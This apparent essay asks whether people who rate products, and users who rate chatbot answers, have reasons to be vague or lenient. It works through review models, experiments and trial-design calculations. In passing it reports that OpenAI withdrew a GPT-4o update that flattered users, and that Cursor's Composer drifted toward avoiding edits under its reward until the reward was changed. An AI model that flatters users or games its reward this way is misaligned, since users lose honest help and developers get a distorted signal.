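Past a certain point, so few people have an innocent reason for silence that readers grow suspicious of it, and the belief constraint forces reviewers to disclose more. Later buyers then see more of what happened to the first buyer but try the product less often, so the subsidy now reduces experimentation.

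That turning point comes only when about 99% of buyers can review if the starting belief is 1/2, and when about 84% can if it is 0.34. Bénabou and Vellodi cite surveys in which around 10% of consumers regularly leave reviews. At that level, the first buyer in the example withholds about 0.3% of experiences. If reviewing is that rare, nearly all the silence comes from people who would not have reviewed anyway, rather than from strategic withholding.

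### The three settings side by side

The percentages below are again for three buyers and a starting belief of 1/2. Where reviewers can only tell the truth or stay silent, 90% of buyers are assumed to be able to review, and the results are compared with those when the same 90% report everything.

| Setting | Who blurs what | Does it help later buyers, compared with honest reports? |
|---|---|---|
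| Commitment: reviewers fix a rule in advance | Reviewers close to the threshold, on either side, all send one vague message. Everyone else is exact. | Yes, by 0.5%. Some vagueness always helps if another purchase is informative at the threshold. |
| Cheap talk: reviewers write what they like afterwards | Everyone who recommends the product is vague, including those with the best experiences. | It depends on the equilibrium: a loss of 1.6% with one grade of "buy", a gain of 0.4% with four. |
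| Verifiable disclosure: reviewers tell the truth or stay silent | Reviewers just below the threshold stay silent. Those with good or very bad experiences report them exactly. | Yes, by about 0.2%. The gain disappears if everyone is able to review. |

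## Do people who leave ratings think of those who come after?

Every version of the model assumes the reviewer wants to help later buyers. This wish leads to a vague review only if the reviewer also realises that a lukewarm report could stop the next purchase, and that later buyers would have learned something from that purchase. A reviewer who wants to help but doesn't think that far ahead will write an honest review.

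### The reasons reviewers give

Smirnov and Starkov base the assumption mainly on a 2020 survey by the review site Trustpilot, in which helping other consumers was among the most common reasons people gave for writing reviews. Bénabou and Vellodi also cite survey evidence that reviewers care about other consumers' welfare.

Such answers are weak evidence that reviewers are deliberately vague. Helping others is a flattering reason to give, and even a sincere answer is equally consistent with honest reviewing. An honest reviewer who warns strangers about a mediocre toaster is trying to help them, while the reviewer in the model might keep quiet about the same toaster so that it gets another chance. Asking people whether they have ever held back a mild complaint for that reason would be more informative.

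The surveys also describe only a minority of consumers. So few people regularly leave reviews that, even if the model is right, nearly all missing reviews must have a cause outside it, as the earlier three-buyer example showed.

### Which experiences go unreported

Ratings cluster at the extremes, as one would expect if people kept moderate experiences to themselves. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) measured the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale in over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. If each rating from one to five stars were equally common, one-star and five-star reviews would make up 40% of the total. The share was higher than that on more than two-thirds of the platforms, including Amazon and Airbnb, but below 30% on RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix.

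Much of the difference comes from how selective reviewers are. Platforms where the average reviewer writes many reviews have fewer extreme ratings, and this variable accounts for 39% of the variation between platforms. Schoenmueller and colleagues found the same pattern within Yelp. For the same restaurants, 57% of infrequent reviewers' ratings had one or five stars, compared with 36% of frequent reviewers' ratings.

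Frequent reviewers might eat out more often, so the researchers also surveyed 95 Yelp users about their restaurant visits. Those who wrote more reviews also reviewed a larger share of the restaurants they went to. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked some people to review the last product they had used and let others choose which product to review. Those who chose gave more extreme ratings.

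This is good evidence that people select which experiences to review, but it doesn't show why. It also fits the model only loosely. In the model, reviewers who can either tell the truth or stay silent withhold mildly bad experiences and report mildly good ones. A general shortage of middling reviews suggests that many people don't find an unremarkable meal worth writing about.

*Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* offers another explanation, that people with moderate experiences are more likely to stop writing reviews. Its analytical model shows that this could produce the familiar pattern of extreme ratings. The same pattern could arise if people find it more rewarding to share extreme opinions, or if extreme experiences are common. None of these mechanisms requires reviewers to think about the next purchase.

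The prediction that a missing rating suggests a bad experience has better support. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who show that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a negative experience than after a positive one. Published ratings therefore make sellers look better than they are.

Nosko and Tadelis proposed scoring eBay sellers by dividing their positive ratings by all their transactions, which takes into account the silent buyers who leave no rating. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* illustrates this with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. eBay shows both as 99% positive. But one has completed 120 transactions and the other 150, so their scores are 82.5% and 66%. The second seller has 50 silent buyers instead of 20, which is a bad sign if unhappy buyers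 tend to stay silent.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Unhappy buyers have reasons to stay silent besides protecting the next purchase. According to Bénabou and Vellodi, Hui and colleagues suggest that buyers may fear retaliation or dislike criticizing. Retaliation was a realistic worry on eBay until May 2008, when the company stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Schoenmueller and colleagues note that ratings are especially positive on Airbnb and the ride-sharing site BlaBlaCar, where each side rates the other, but two platforms aren't enough to establish a pattern.

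Bénabou and Vellodi argue that their model has an advantage because a single motive explains both why extreme reviews are common and why silence is bad news. If reviewing is a chore that people do only when they have something informative to report, extreme reviews will be common, but silence needn't be bad news on average. A combination of ordinary motives could still produce both patterns. Some people can't be bothered to leave a review, some want to complain, and others would rather not upset a seller.

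The explanations differ in which experiences they expect to be missing, and in what would make people report them:

| Why a buyer stays silent | Which experiences go missing | What should make people report them |
|---|---|---|
| To protect the next purchase | Mildly bad ones, when the next buyer is close to not buying | Evidence that one complaint won't stop people buying |
| Reviewing is too much trouble | Middling ones, good and bad | A shorter form |
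| The seller might retaliate | Bad ones, including very bad ones | Hiding the reviewer's identity from the seller |
| The buyer has no strong feelings to express | Middling ones, good and bad | A direct request for a rating |

The clearest test would vary how secure the product's reputation looks. A shop could randomly show some buyers a product page with a few mixed reviews and others a page with hundreds of good ones, then invite everyone to review. Under the model, mildly disappointed buyers who saw the mixed reviews should be more likely to stay silent, because their complaint could be the one that stops others from buying. If people instead review when they think it will be useful, those buyers should be more likely to review, because one more opinion adds more when there are few. Fear of the seller should affect both groups about equally.

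Random assignment matters because new and established products attract different people. Schoenmueller and colleagues cite work by Li and Hitt showing that early reviews tend to be extreme and positive because early buyers are unusual. A simple comparison of new and old products could not separate this effect from any wish among raters to protect new products.

Refund requests could provide another test. People who ask for their money back have presumably had a very bad experience. The model predicts that they will leave a review if they can, because they would rather others stopped buying. If they review as rarely as mildly disappointed buyers do, fear or politeness is the likelier explanation.

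### Paying to inform strangers

Laboratory experiments can show whether people will give up money to inform those who come after them. For *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) ran nine sessions in which 15 people guessed whether a randomly selected option was blue or orange. Each person received a private hint that was right two times out of three and earned €1 for a correct guess.

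In each session, everyone could see the guesses of seven "observed" people as the round went on, but nobody could see the guesses of the other eight, who were "unobserved". An observed person who follows their own hint passes it on to everyone who guesses later, while one who copies the majority adds no new information. Unobserved people could not help others by following their own hints, so March and Ziegelmeyer could use them as a benchmark.

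When a participant's hint pointed to orange but blue led by two among the earlier guesses, for example, blue was right about 60% of the time, so guessing orange cost about 20 cents on average. Across all situations where going against one's own hint earned more on average, unobserved participants went against it 76% of the time. Observed participants did so 65% of the time in the first main part of the session, 54% in the next and 47% in the last.

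Some of this reluctance to follow the crowd was a mistake. Unobserved participants also trusted their own hints too much when the odds were close, although nobody else could benefit from their guesses. Observed participants did this more. Early in a round, they followed their own hints against a small majority more often than unobserved participants did, but not in the last two guessing periods. If they had simply wanted to look independent, the number of people who could still learn from them should not have mattered.

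March and Ziegelmeyer think participants gradually realised that a small sacrifice could help many others. In a second experiment, the researchers revealed the hints behind the public guesses after each round, so participants could learn how informative those guesses were. The difference between observed and unobserved participants grew.

Concern for others made people more informative in these experiments, but it makes them vaguer in the review model. Both can be true because everyone in the laboratory receives a hint whatever the previous person does, so nobody can stop new information from arriving by being honest. The experiments support the assumption that people care about those who come after them, but they don't test whether people would hide a bad experience to keep others trying.

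These results also cast doubt on the model's other main assumption, that buyers think only of themselves. Participants gave up some of their expected earnings to benefit later people. If buyers did the same, reviewers would have less to gain from being vague. In the earlier example, a second buyer with an honest belief of 0.32 expects to lose 0.04 by purchasing, while the third expects to gain 0.17. A second buyer who values a stranger's gain about a quarter as much as their own would buy even without a vague review.

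Shoppers may well be less generous than that. Smirnov and Starkov still expect some altruism towards fellow consumers, but they cite experiments by Falk and Szech in which people behaved less morally in market settings. It is also easier to be generous with 20 cents in a laboratory than with the price of a disappointing holiday.

Peng, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Optional Disclosure and Observational Learning*, studied a situation closer to reviewing, where people choose whether to reveal their decisions to others. They found some evidence that people take others into account when they choose. But revealing a decision differs from revealing how it turned out. A direct test of the review model would let participants learn about a risky option only by trying it, and check whether those with mildly bad results keep quiet while someone else could still try it.

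### What stops people from giving chatbots feedback

Chatbot users give different reasons for staying silent. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about conversations that went wrong and what they did next. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, and five used them mainly for simpler things such as factual questions and clothing recommendations.

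The most common reason for not giving feedback was effort. When an answer disappointed them, many participants just repeated or rephrased the request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Several found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer. Others gave up and did the work themselves, started a new chat or tried another chatbot. Four of the five less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback.

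Sharma and colleagues group these difficulties into four barriers: the chatbot loses track of the goal, users can't easily check its answers, neither side communicates clearly, and one or both give too little information. One participant said they checked only the overall structure of an answer and relied on a "gut check" for the rest. Such a user may rate an answer wrongly with no strategic motive, because they don't know how good it is.

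In a second study, the researchers tested whether a better interface would help. They built FeedbackGPT, a modified chat window that lets users comment on particular passages, compare answers side by side, and answer clarifying questions from the model when their feedback is vague. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, in random order.

| Measure of users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
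|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Specifies what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in clear wording. The two systems' answers had similar rates of problems, so a worse chatbot doesn't explain why users wrote more. The same people gave much better feedback when they had better tools, which suggests that much poor feedback comes from the interface rather than from users' goals. But nine of the 20 users still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

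These results mostly concern typed feedback, whereas a thumbs-down requires no wording. But effort alone doesn't seem to explain when people click and when they type. In the large Chinese sample described earlier, Hong and colleagues flagged about 160 repeated questions for every explicit dislike, although repeating a question takes more effort than clicking. Some people may have repeated themselves for other reasons, but the obvious difference is that a repeated question can get the user a better answer straight away, which a click usually can't.

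This could mean that users care little about anyone else, or that they don't realise a click might help anyone. Sharma and colleagues point out that thumbs buttons don't show users what happens to their feedback, and cite research on organisations showing that people give more feedback when its benefits are clear.

The few people who do click may differ from those who don't. They get little in return, so they may be unusually helpful, unusually annoyed or hoping to change the answers they get themselves. We can't tell from the interviews, because the questions were about participants' own conversations, and the surveys in the second study also covered only each user's own experience. Neither study measured concern for other users, and we can't infer it from evidence about people's typed corrections.

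### Teaching the assistant or helping the next user

A user can care about what a rating will do without caring about anyone else. Some participants in the second study used ratings as instructions. In FeedbackGPT, they could highlight passages in green for "good" or red for "needs improvement", and the system included these marks in the next request. One participant used praise both to report satisfaction with the last draft and to control the next one, saying that marking passages "gave me confidence the model won't change the parts I want to keep".

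The difference between reporting and teaching matters more if an assistant adapts to each user over time. Suppose an assistant estimates how much someone likes long answers, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 after each thumbs-up and towards 0 after each thumbs-down. The estimate starts at 0.8, but the user likes only three long answers in ten. If the user rates ten long answers honestly, the estimate will fall to about 0.47 on average. If the user clicks thumbs-down on all ten, including the ones they liked, it will fall to 0.28, which is close to the true value of 0.3.

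A developer who read those ten clicks as honest reports would conclude that the user hated every long answer. The clicks are strategic, as in the review model, but the user exaggerates instead of being vague, and does so for their own benefit. The user might click honestly again once the assistant had learned the preference, so the meaning of a click would also change over time.

The incentive to teach is much weaker if the developer trains one shared model on everyone's clicks. A single user's click then has almost no effect on the answers that user will get, though it may contribute slightly to the answers everyone gets. A user who understands this and still clicks to improve the assistant is acting mainly for other people, while one who thinks the assistant is learning from them personally may be clicking for selfish reasons.

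A developer could separate the two motives by changing what users know about their clicks. It could randomly assign users to be told either that their ratings will affect only their own future answers or that they will affect only other people's, provided both statements are true. The number of clicks in the second group would show how much users will do for strangers. To find out whether those users are also being vague, the developer would need to ask a random sample in each group for a detailed private rating of the same answer. If mildly dissatisfied users were especially likely not to click when only other people were affected, that would suggest the behaviour in the review model.

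## Does the argument carry over from shoppers to chatbot users?

Suppose the people who rate chatbot answers want to help future users. In the review model, that wish makes reviews vague only because a shopper who reads a review may decide not to buy, and then has no experience to report. A thumbs button works differently in almost every respect. The table compares it with a public ratings page, such as one for an add-on that people can install in their assistant.

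| What the review model assumes | Ordinary thumbs button | Public ratings page for an add-on |
|---|---|---|
| The next user reads the rating | No, the developer does | Yes |
| A bad rating stops use, and so stops information | No, other users carry on whatever one person clicks | Yes, if the add-on has few ratings |
| Nobody keeps a private record | No, the developer stores the rating and the conversation | Partly, since the marketplace may record how people use the add-on |
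| The next user is short-sighted | Probably, but the developer decides which version to test | Probably |
| The rater knows all this | Rarely | More often, since everyone can see the ratings |

### Other people keep using the chatbot

The next user doesn't see a thumbs-down. They ask a question, get an answer from whichever version the developer is running, and may rate it too. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. One rejected suggestion has almost no effect on that number.

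Ordinary thumbs feedback is therefore close to the case in which Bénabou and Vellodi see no reason to withhold information, because new reports arrive regardless of earlier ones. Clicking thumbs-up on a mediocre answer out of kindness doesn't bring in more ratings from others and only gives the developer a less accurate picture.

A disappointed user may give up on the assistant because of a bad answer, and giving that answer a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down would not bring them back.

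Short-sightedness also matters less for chatbots than in the model, where each shopper decides whether to experiment and ignores what others would learn. Chatbot users choose whether to open the app, but the developer decides which version answers them. A developer that expects to serve the same people next year has a reason to accept some weak answers now to gain information.

Even a rater who wanted to protect a new version would struggle to do it well. Reviewers in the model can see all the earlier reviews, so they know how close the next buyer is to refusing and therefore which experiences to blur. A chatbot user usually doesn't know what ratings other people gave, whether the answer came from a trial version, or what result would end the trial, so they can't tell which experiences to blur.

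### What a private record changes

In the model, nobody else ever learns what a reviewer holds back. A chatbot developer privately stores every report and decides what later people see. It often has the whole conversation as well as the click, so it can go back to the question and the answer.

The record has gaps. For example, Anthropic doesn't combine a user's feedback with their other conversations, which protects privacy but makes it harder to tell whether a thumbs-down reflects a harsh rater or a bad answer.

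Storing reports isn't enough to make people willing to try something new. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how a planner with a central memory can encourage people to experiment. In the paper's example, people take turns choosing between two options, each with a fixed payoff that nobody knows at the start. Option A's payoff is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 5, for an average of 2. Option B's payoff is between −5 and 5 and averages 0, so the first person picks A.

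If everyone could see A's reward, the second person would try B only if that reward was below 0, which has a 1 in 6 chance. A planner who keeps the result private can instead recommend B whenever A's reward was 1 or less. The second person then knows only that A's reward was between −1 and 1. The average of that range is 0, the same as B's average, so the second person is willing to try B. This doubles the chance that the second person tries B to 1 in 3.

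Later people have more reason to follow a recommendation to choose B, because the planner may already have tested both options and found B better. That lets the planner include some further experiments among the recommendations. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who have to experiment stays below a fixed limit, however large the crowd is, and that everyone after them gets the better option. The average loss per person, compared with what a planner who could give orders would achieve, shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

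The navigation app Waze faces the same problem, because it can only learn about traffic on a road if some of its users drive there. Kremer and colleagues cite its president's admission that Waze sometimes recommends a route because it lacks information about it. It can't do this too often, or drivers will stop using the app.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, work out how often a recommender can endorse films without evidence that they are good and still have viewers follow its recommendations. Suppose a new film has a 45% chance of being good. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad one is worth 0, and watching costs 0.5, so nobody would watch without a recommendation. The recommender's own research identifies one good film in five before release and never wrongly approves a bad one.

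If the recommender recommended every film to everyone, viewers would learn nothing from a recommendation and wouldn't watch. But the paper's formula implies that it can recommend an unproven film to about 47% of viewers. Someone who receives a recommendation then thinks the film has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough to make watching worthwhile. Those viewers find out whether the film is good, and the recommender can tell everyone else.

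In both papers, the planner sees everything but is vague in what it tells the next user. Smirnov and Starkov explain that their own result differs because a planner remembers the details and can therefore give people a plain yes or no, whereas a review has to serve as both the recommendation and the only record. With a central memory, raters can be completely honest without discouraging the next person from trying the product.

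Bénabou and Vellodi point out that research on such planners largely assumes that the planner observes every experience, so it doesn't explain why people would give feedback. It also assumes that the planner wants what is best for users. Kremer and colleagues think this is roughly true of the travel site TripAdvisor, which earns money from advertising and needs visitors to find it useful.

If a chatbot developer launched whatever kept people chatting longest, a rater who knew this might exaggerate complaints to compensate, and the developer might learn to discount them. That would be an ordinary conflict between an adviser and a listener who want different things, unrelated to keeping the next person experimenting.

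### A trial on a fixed share of users

A chatbot developer can experiment more easily than Waze because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to take part. Suppose an assistant has a million users who each ask ten questions a week, and they like 70% of its answers. To test a shorter answer style, the developer gives it to a random 5% of users for one week, regardless of the early ratings. Those users receive 500,000 answers. If they rate one in 500, the developer gets 1,000 ratings, and it adopts the new style if at least 70% are thumbs-up.

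Now suppose users like only 68% of the shorter answers. With honest ratings, the developer will correctly keep the old style about nine times in ten. But if one in ten unhappy raters clicks thumbs-up to give the new style a chance, the expected share of thumbs-up rises to 71.2%, and the developer will adopt the worse style about four times in five. If those raters stayed silent instead, the expected share would still be 70.2%.

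Adopting the new style would mean about 200,000 fewer liked answers every week. The raters' kindness has no offsetting benefit, because the trial would have run for the full week anyway.

The trial also means that users like about 10,000 fewer answers that week than they would have with the old style. The developer controls the size of this loss by choosing how many users to include and for how long, so it doesn't need raters to manage the experiment.

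Kremer and colleagues add a reason why users might accept this arrangement. If people think they are equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, their interests match the planner's, so they will follow the policy that is best for everyone. In the earlier shopping example, with a belief of 0.32, the second buyer expects to lose 0.04 by following the planner's recommendations and the third expects to gain 0.17. Someone who is equally likely to be either expects to gain about 0.07. Chatbot users are in much the same situation, since they rarely know whether they are helping to test a version or benefiting from somebody else's test.

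### Public pages bring the conflict back

The original argument applies much better when users can read each other's ratings. For example, an add-on that turns meeting notes into calendar entries might have three mixed ratings on its page. Installing it takes time and requires access to private files, so one more lukewarm rating may well put the next person off. Nobody would then find out whether the add-on works better for other kinds of meetings. A helpful reviewer who was only slightly disappointed therefore has a reason to be vague.

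The same reviewer could be frank about a famous assistant with thousands of good ratings, so the conflict should mostly affect new and little-known add-ons.

The company that runs the marketplace could reduce the conflict by showing each new add-on to a random group of people, so that the add-on's chances don't depend on its first few reviews. Che and Hörner discuss a similar proposal for search engines, which would randomly move some new pages up the results so that people discover them. They warn that the engine must do this sparingly, or people will stop trusting the results. The marketplace could also ask for a private rating as well as the public one, so that a reviewer could tell the company everything without putting off the next customer.

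### Trials that stop at the first bad sign

A developer that ends a trial too readily can create the same conflict without publishing any ratings. The calculation below replaces the third buyer in the earlier example with a launch decision.

A new version of an assistant is equally likely to be good or bad. Compared with the current version, a good one is worth 2 more to each user and a bad one is worth 1 less. Buyers had the same gains and losses after paying the price, so the new version is worth using if the chance that it is good is at least 1/3. A tester has a poor experience with it and now thinks that chance is 0.32. If the trial continues, one more tester will try it and report honestly. The developer will then launch it to 1,000 users if the developer thinks the chance is at least 1/3.

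Suppose the developer ends the trial as soon as its belief falls below 1/3. This spares the next tester an expected loss of 0.04, but continuing the trial is worth about 0.17 to each of the 1,000 users. The first tester can see that an honest report would end the trial and forfeit that gain.

The alternative is to decide in advance that two testers will try the new version whatever the first one reports. The table shows the total expected gain for the second tester and the 1,000 users.

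| What the first tester reports | Trial stops if the belief falls below 1/3 | Trial always includes two testers |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: a 0.32 chance that it is good | 0 | 173.5 |
| A slight exaggeration: 1/3 | 172.9 | 172.9 |
| A large exaggeration: 1/2 | 96 | 96 |

Under the stopping rule, a slight exaggeration is by far the best report, but the truth is best when the test has a fixed length, because the second tester will then try the version whatever the first one reports. The first tester's report therefore affects only the launch decision, and exaggerating makes a bad launch more likely.

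With a fixed length, the second tester has to go ahead even if the first tester's experience was so bad that the chance of a good version is only 0.05. The second tester then expects to lose 0.85 and is very unlikely to change the decision. The developer can avoid this by stopping only when another test is expected to do more harm than good, counting everyone involved. In this example, that means stopping when the chance of a good version is below about 0.08, instead of 1/3. An honest tester would agree with every decision under that rule, and so would have no reason to exaggerate.

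Either rule works only if testers believe the developer will follow it. If they suspect that one bad report will still end the trial, the left-hand column applies.

Developers do act quickly on bad signs, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. That decision is consistent with the review model, in which even someone who values experimentation wants to stop when the evidence is bad enough.

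OpenAI also said it would add an optional "alpha" phase to some tests, for people who want to give direct feedback before a launch. These volunteers would resemble the reviewers in the economic model more than ordinary users do, because they would know they are testing something new and some would want it to succeed. Telling them in advance how long the test will last would remove one reason to give lenient feedback.

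### Learners that never try again

Software can also stop an experiment too early. A learning system that avoids whatever has scored badly will correct its rating of an option it overrates, because it keeps using that option, but it stops using an option it underrates and so never gets the results that would correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect.

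Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying a disliked option, but less often. For example, suppose an option is worth 0, and the first trial comes out at either +1 or −1 with equal probability. After +1, the learner tries it nine more times, and after −1 only once more. If the later trials average 0, the learner ends up with an estimate of +0.1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The average estimate is −0.2, below the true value of 0, even though no single measurement is faulty.

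*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) studies this problem in an AI system that repeatedly revises its own software for understanding video. The system tests a possible change once and drops it if it scores worse than the current software. Suppose the change is really better by Δ, and the test has a random error with standard deviation σ. The current software's score may also be too high by an amount ω, since the system may have picked that software partly because it got lucky in an earlier test. If the system gives a rejected change another chance with probability ρ, the chance that it loses a good change for ever is

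(1 − ρ) × Φ((ω − Δ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

This comes to 28% for a change that is better by 1, with a random error of 2 and a 10% chance of reconsideration. It rises to 45% if the current software's score is also inflated by 1. The system never expanded its budget in six of 12 runs of one type. That fits the formula, but according to the paper, 12 runs are too few to rule out that ω is zero.

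Suppose a user's rating is the first test of a chatbot's behaviour. A user who knew that one thumbs-down could end a promising behaviour for good would have the same reason to be lenient as someone reviewing a struggling product.

Cursor's Tab shows how a system can stop collecting evidence about suggestions that users dislike. Jackson and colleagues illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

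0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

So a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold works like the buying threshold in the review model. Users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see, so if Tab wrongly puts a kind of suggestion below 25%, there may be little feedback to correct the estimate.

The model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept the ones it makes 28% more often. That is probably good for programmers, who find bad suggestions distracting. The figures don't show how many of the missing suggestions would have been useful. But the training method allows some randomness in what the model suggests, so users should still get to judge some doubtful suggestions.

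Part of the reward for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. The share of answers with edits was falling steeply and would have kept falling if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

A programmer who wanted Composer to keep attempting difficult edits would have had some reason to rate an edit leniently if it nearly worked. But the developer can solve this problem better than users can, and without asking them to rate dishonestly. It can set aside a small random share of answers for behaviours that scored badly earlier, and keep that share fixed regardless of how users rate them. In the formula above, raising the chance of reconsideration from 10% to 50% cuts the risk of losing the good change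 from 28% to 15%.

### Is one click too small to matter?

One objection is that a single click has too little influence to matter, so raters have no reason to be strategic. The usual reply is that a small influence on a decision can still matter if the decision affects a great many people. Which is right depends on how the developer uses the ratings.

In the one-week trial of shorter answers, with 1,000 ratings and a pass mark of 70%, a rater's click decides the outcome only if exactly 699 of the other 999 raters clicked thumbs-up. If every approval rate between 60% and 80% seemed equally likely for the new style before the trial, the chance of that is about 1 in 200. This is larger than many people would guess, and the decision affects ten million answers a week.

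But if one click can change the decision, the two styles must be about equally good. Suppose an unhappy rater clicks thumbs-up and changes the decision. An honest click would have left the new style with 699 likes out of 1,000, so the best estimate is that users like 69.9% of the new answers, compared with 70% of the old ones. The mistake therefore means about 10,000 fewer liked answers a week. With a 1 in 200 chance of making it, the expected loss is about 50 liked answers a week.

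That is a surprisingly large effect for one dishonest click, but it shrinks quickly as ratings increase. With ten times as many ratings, a click is a tenth as likely to be decisive and does a tenth as much harm when it is. The expected harm falls to half an answer a week, or to five if the number of users also grows tenfold. So the expected harm from one click still falls as more people use the chatbot, as long as ratings grow in line with users.

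The calculation changes if the developer looks at the first 100 ratings and ends the trial when fewer than 70 are thumbs-up. Each of those 100 raters has about a 1 in 20 chance of deciding whether the trial continues. A close result also no longer means that little is at stake, because after only 100 ratings the new style could still easily be several points better or worse than the old one. If the trial continues, the developer can wait to see whether the new style looks better at the end before adopting it.

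For an unhappy rater whose click would decide the matter, that opportunity is worth about 1.2 percentage points on average, or roughly 120,000 liked answers a week. A 1 in 20 chance of it is worth about 6,000 liked answers a week. So a false thumbs-up, which does a little harm in the fixed trial, does a lot of good here because it keeps the developer from acting too soon.

One click can therefore matter a great deal, and it matters most when a developer bases a large decision on a few early ratings. To act on this, a rater would have to know that they were among the first 100 and what the pass mark was. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't know either of these things, though a volunteer in a small, well-publicised trial might.

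## What if raters and future users want different answers?

In the review model, a good product is good for everyone, but chatbot users often disagree about what makes a good answer. Someone who asks why a tap is dripping may want a full explanation or just three lines of instructions. A thumbs-down on the long version from someone who likes short answers can be accurate and still mislead the developer about what the next user wants.

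Disagreement like this is easy to mistake for noise, because the same answer gets different ratings, but collecting more clicks won't remove it.

### What readers can learn from a like

*A Theory of Likes* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2026) studies ratings from people whose tastes differ. Each product is one of four variants. A good one is worth 1 to everybody and a bad one is worth 0. The other two are controversial. To a person with taste i, a number between −1/2 and 1/2, one is worth 1/2 + i and the other 1/2 − i. Raters don't act strategically. They give a like if the product was worth at least R to them, and a dislike otherwise. The next person then chooses between the rated product and an unrated one, knowing R and how common each taste is, but not the rater's own taste.

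A rating then carries objective news about whether the product is good or bad, and subjective news about which controversial variant it might be. Readers all welcome the same objective news, but subjective news that pleases one reader disappoints another.

Suppose that a quarter of the add-ons that summarise meetings are excellent, a quarter useless, a quarter thorough and a quarter brief. For 80% of users, a thorough one is worth 0.8 and a brief one 0.2. For the other 20%, these values are reversed. An unrated add-on is worth 0.5 on average to both groups. The table shows how much one rating adds to this average.

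| Standard for a like | Chance of a like | Gain for the 80% | Gain for the 20% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (0.1) | 75% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Intermediate (0.5) | 50% | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.152 |
| Strict (0.9) | 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Under the lenient standard, everyone likes everything except the useless add-on, and under the strict one, everyone likes only the excellent add-on. In both cases, every rater would have clicked the same button, so the click gives no information about taste. Under the intermediate standard, people like the controversial add-on that suits them. A liked add-on is then four times as likely to be thorough as brief, which helps the majority more than it harms the minority.

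If tastes were evenly split, the intermediate standard would also give 0.125. Benkert and Schmutzler prove that with balanced tastes an intermediate standard never beats the better of the two extremes, because the gains and losses from subjective content cancel out. A very lenient standard is best when bad products are more common than good ones, since a dislike then identifies the bad ones, and a very strict standard is best when good products are more common.

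People with minority tastes can benefit from installing add-ons that other people dislike. Suppose 45% of add-ons are thorough, 45% brief, 5% excellent and 5% useless. Under the intermediate standard, a disliked add-on is worth 0.61 to someone in the minority, compared with 0.39 for a liked one.

A platform that earns money from each installation wants frequent likes. In the table, it would choose the lenient standard, although users do better with the intermediate one. The conflict is sharper when good products are common. If 40% of add-ons are excellent, 10% are useless and tastes are balanced, a strict standard gives users an average gain of 0.14 and leads 40% of them to install the rated add-on. A lenient standard reduces the gain to 0.065, but 90% install it. Benkert and Schmutzler prove that the most lenient standard maximises sales, whatever people's tastes, if good products are at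 least as common as bad ones. They cite Uber as a company that influences the standard by telling riders that five stars means the ride went without issues.

A thumbs-up that other users never see doesn't help the developer make a sale, so this pressure mainly affects public pages. But the developer still influences the standard raters apply through the wording next to the buttons. People who would click thumbs-up if asked whether an answer was at all useful might not if asked whether it was excellent.

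Collecting more ratings may not reveal what people disagree about. When tastes are evenly split and the standard is intermediate, thorough and brief add-ons both end up with 50% likes, however many people rate them. Readers can tell that such an add-on is controversial, but not whether it is thorough or brief. With the 80–20 split, the two kinds would instead settle at 80% and 20% likes.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

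People who want different answers may also try to influence the result. Suppose an assistant has one setting for answer length, from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). The developer asks three users what length they want and uses the average. Their preferred lengths are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7.

| | User who wants 0.2 | User who wants 0.6 | User who wants 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
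| The user who wants 0.7 exaggerates | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The user who wants 0.2 responds | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 |
| The user who wants 0.6 responds | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |

After the last step, nobody can do better by changing their vote. Two users have voted at the ends of the scale, and even the one with a moderate preference has overstated it.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that a vote like this has only one stable outcome. For three users with equal weight, that outcome is the middle value of their three preferred lengths, 1/3 and 2/3. The last two numbers are the averages when one or two users vote 1 and the rest vote 0. Here the five numbers are 0.2, 1/3, 0.6, 2/3 and 0.7, so the outcome is 0.6.

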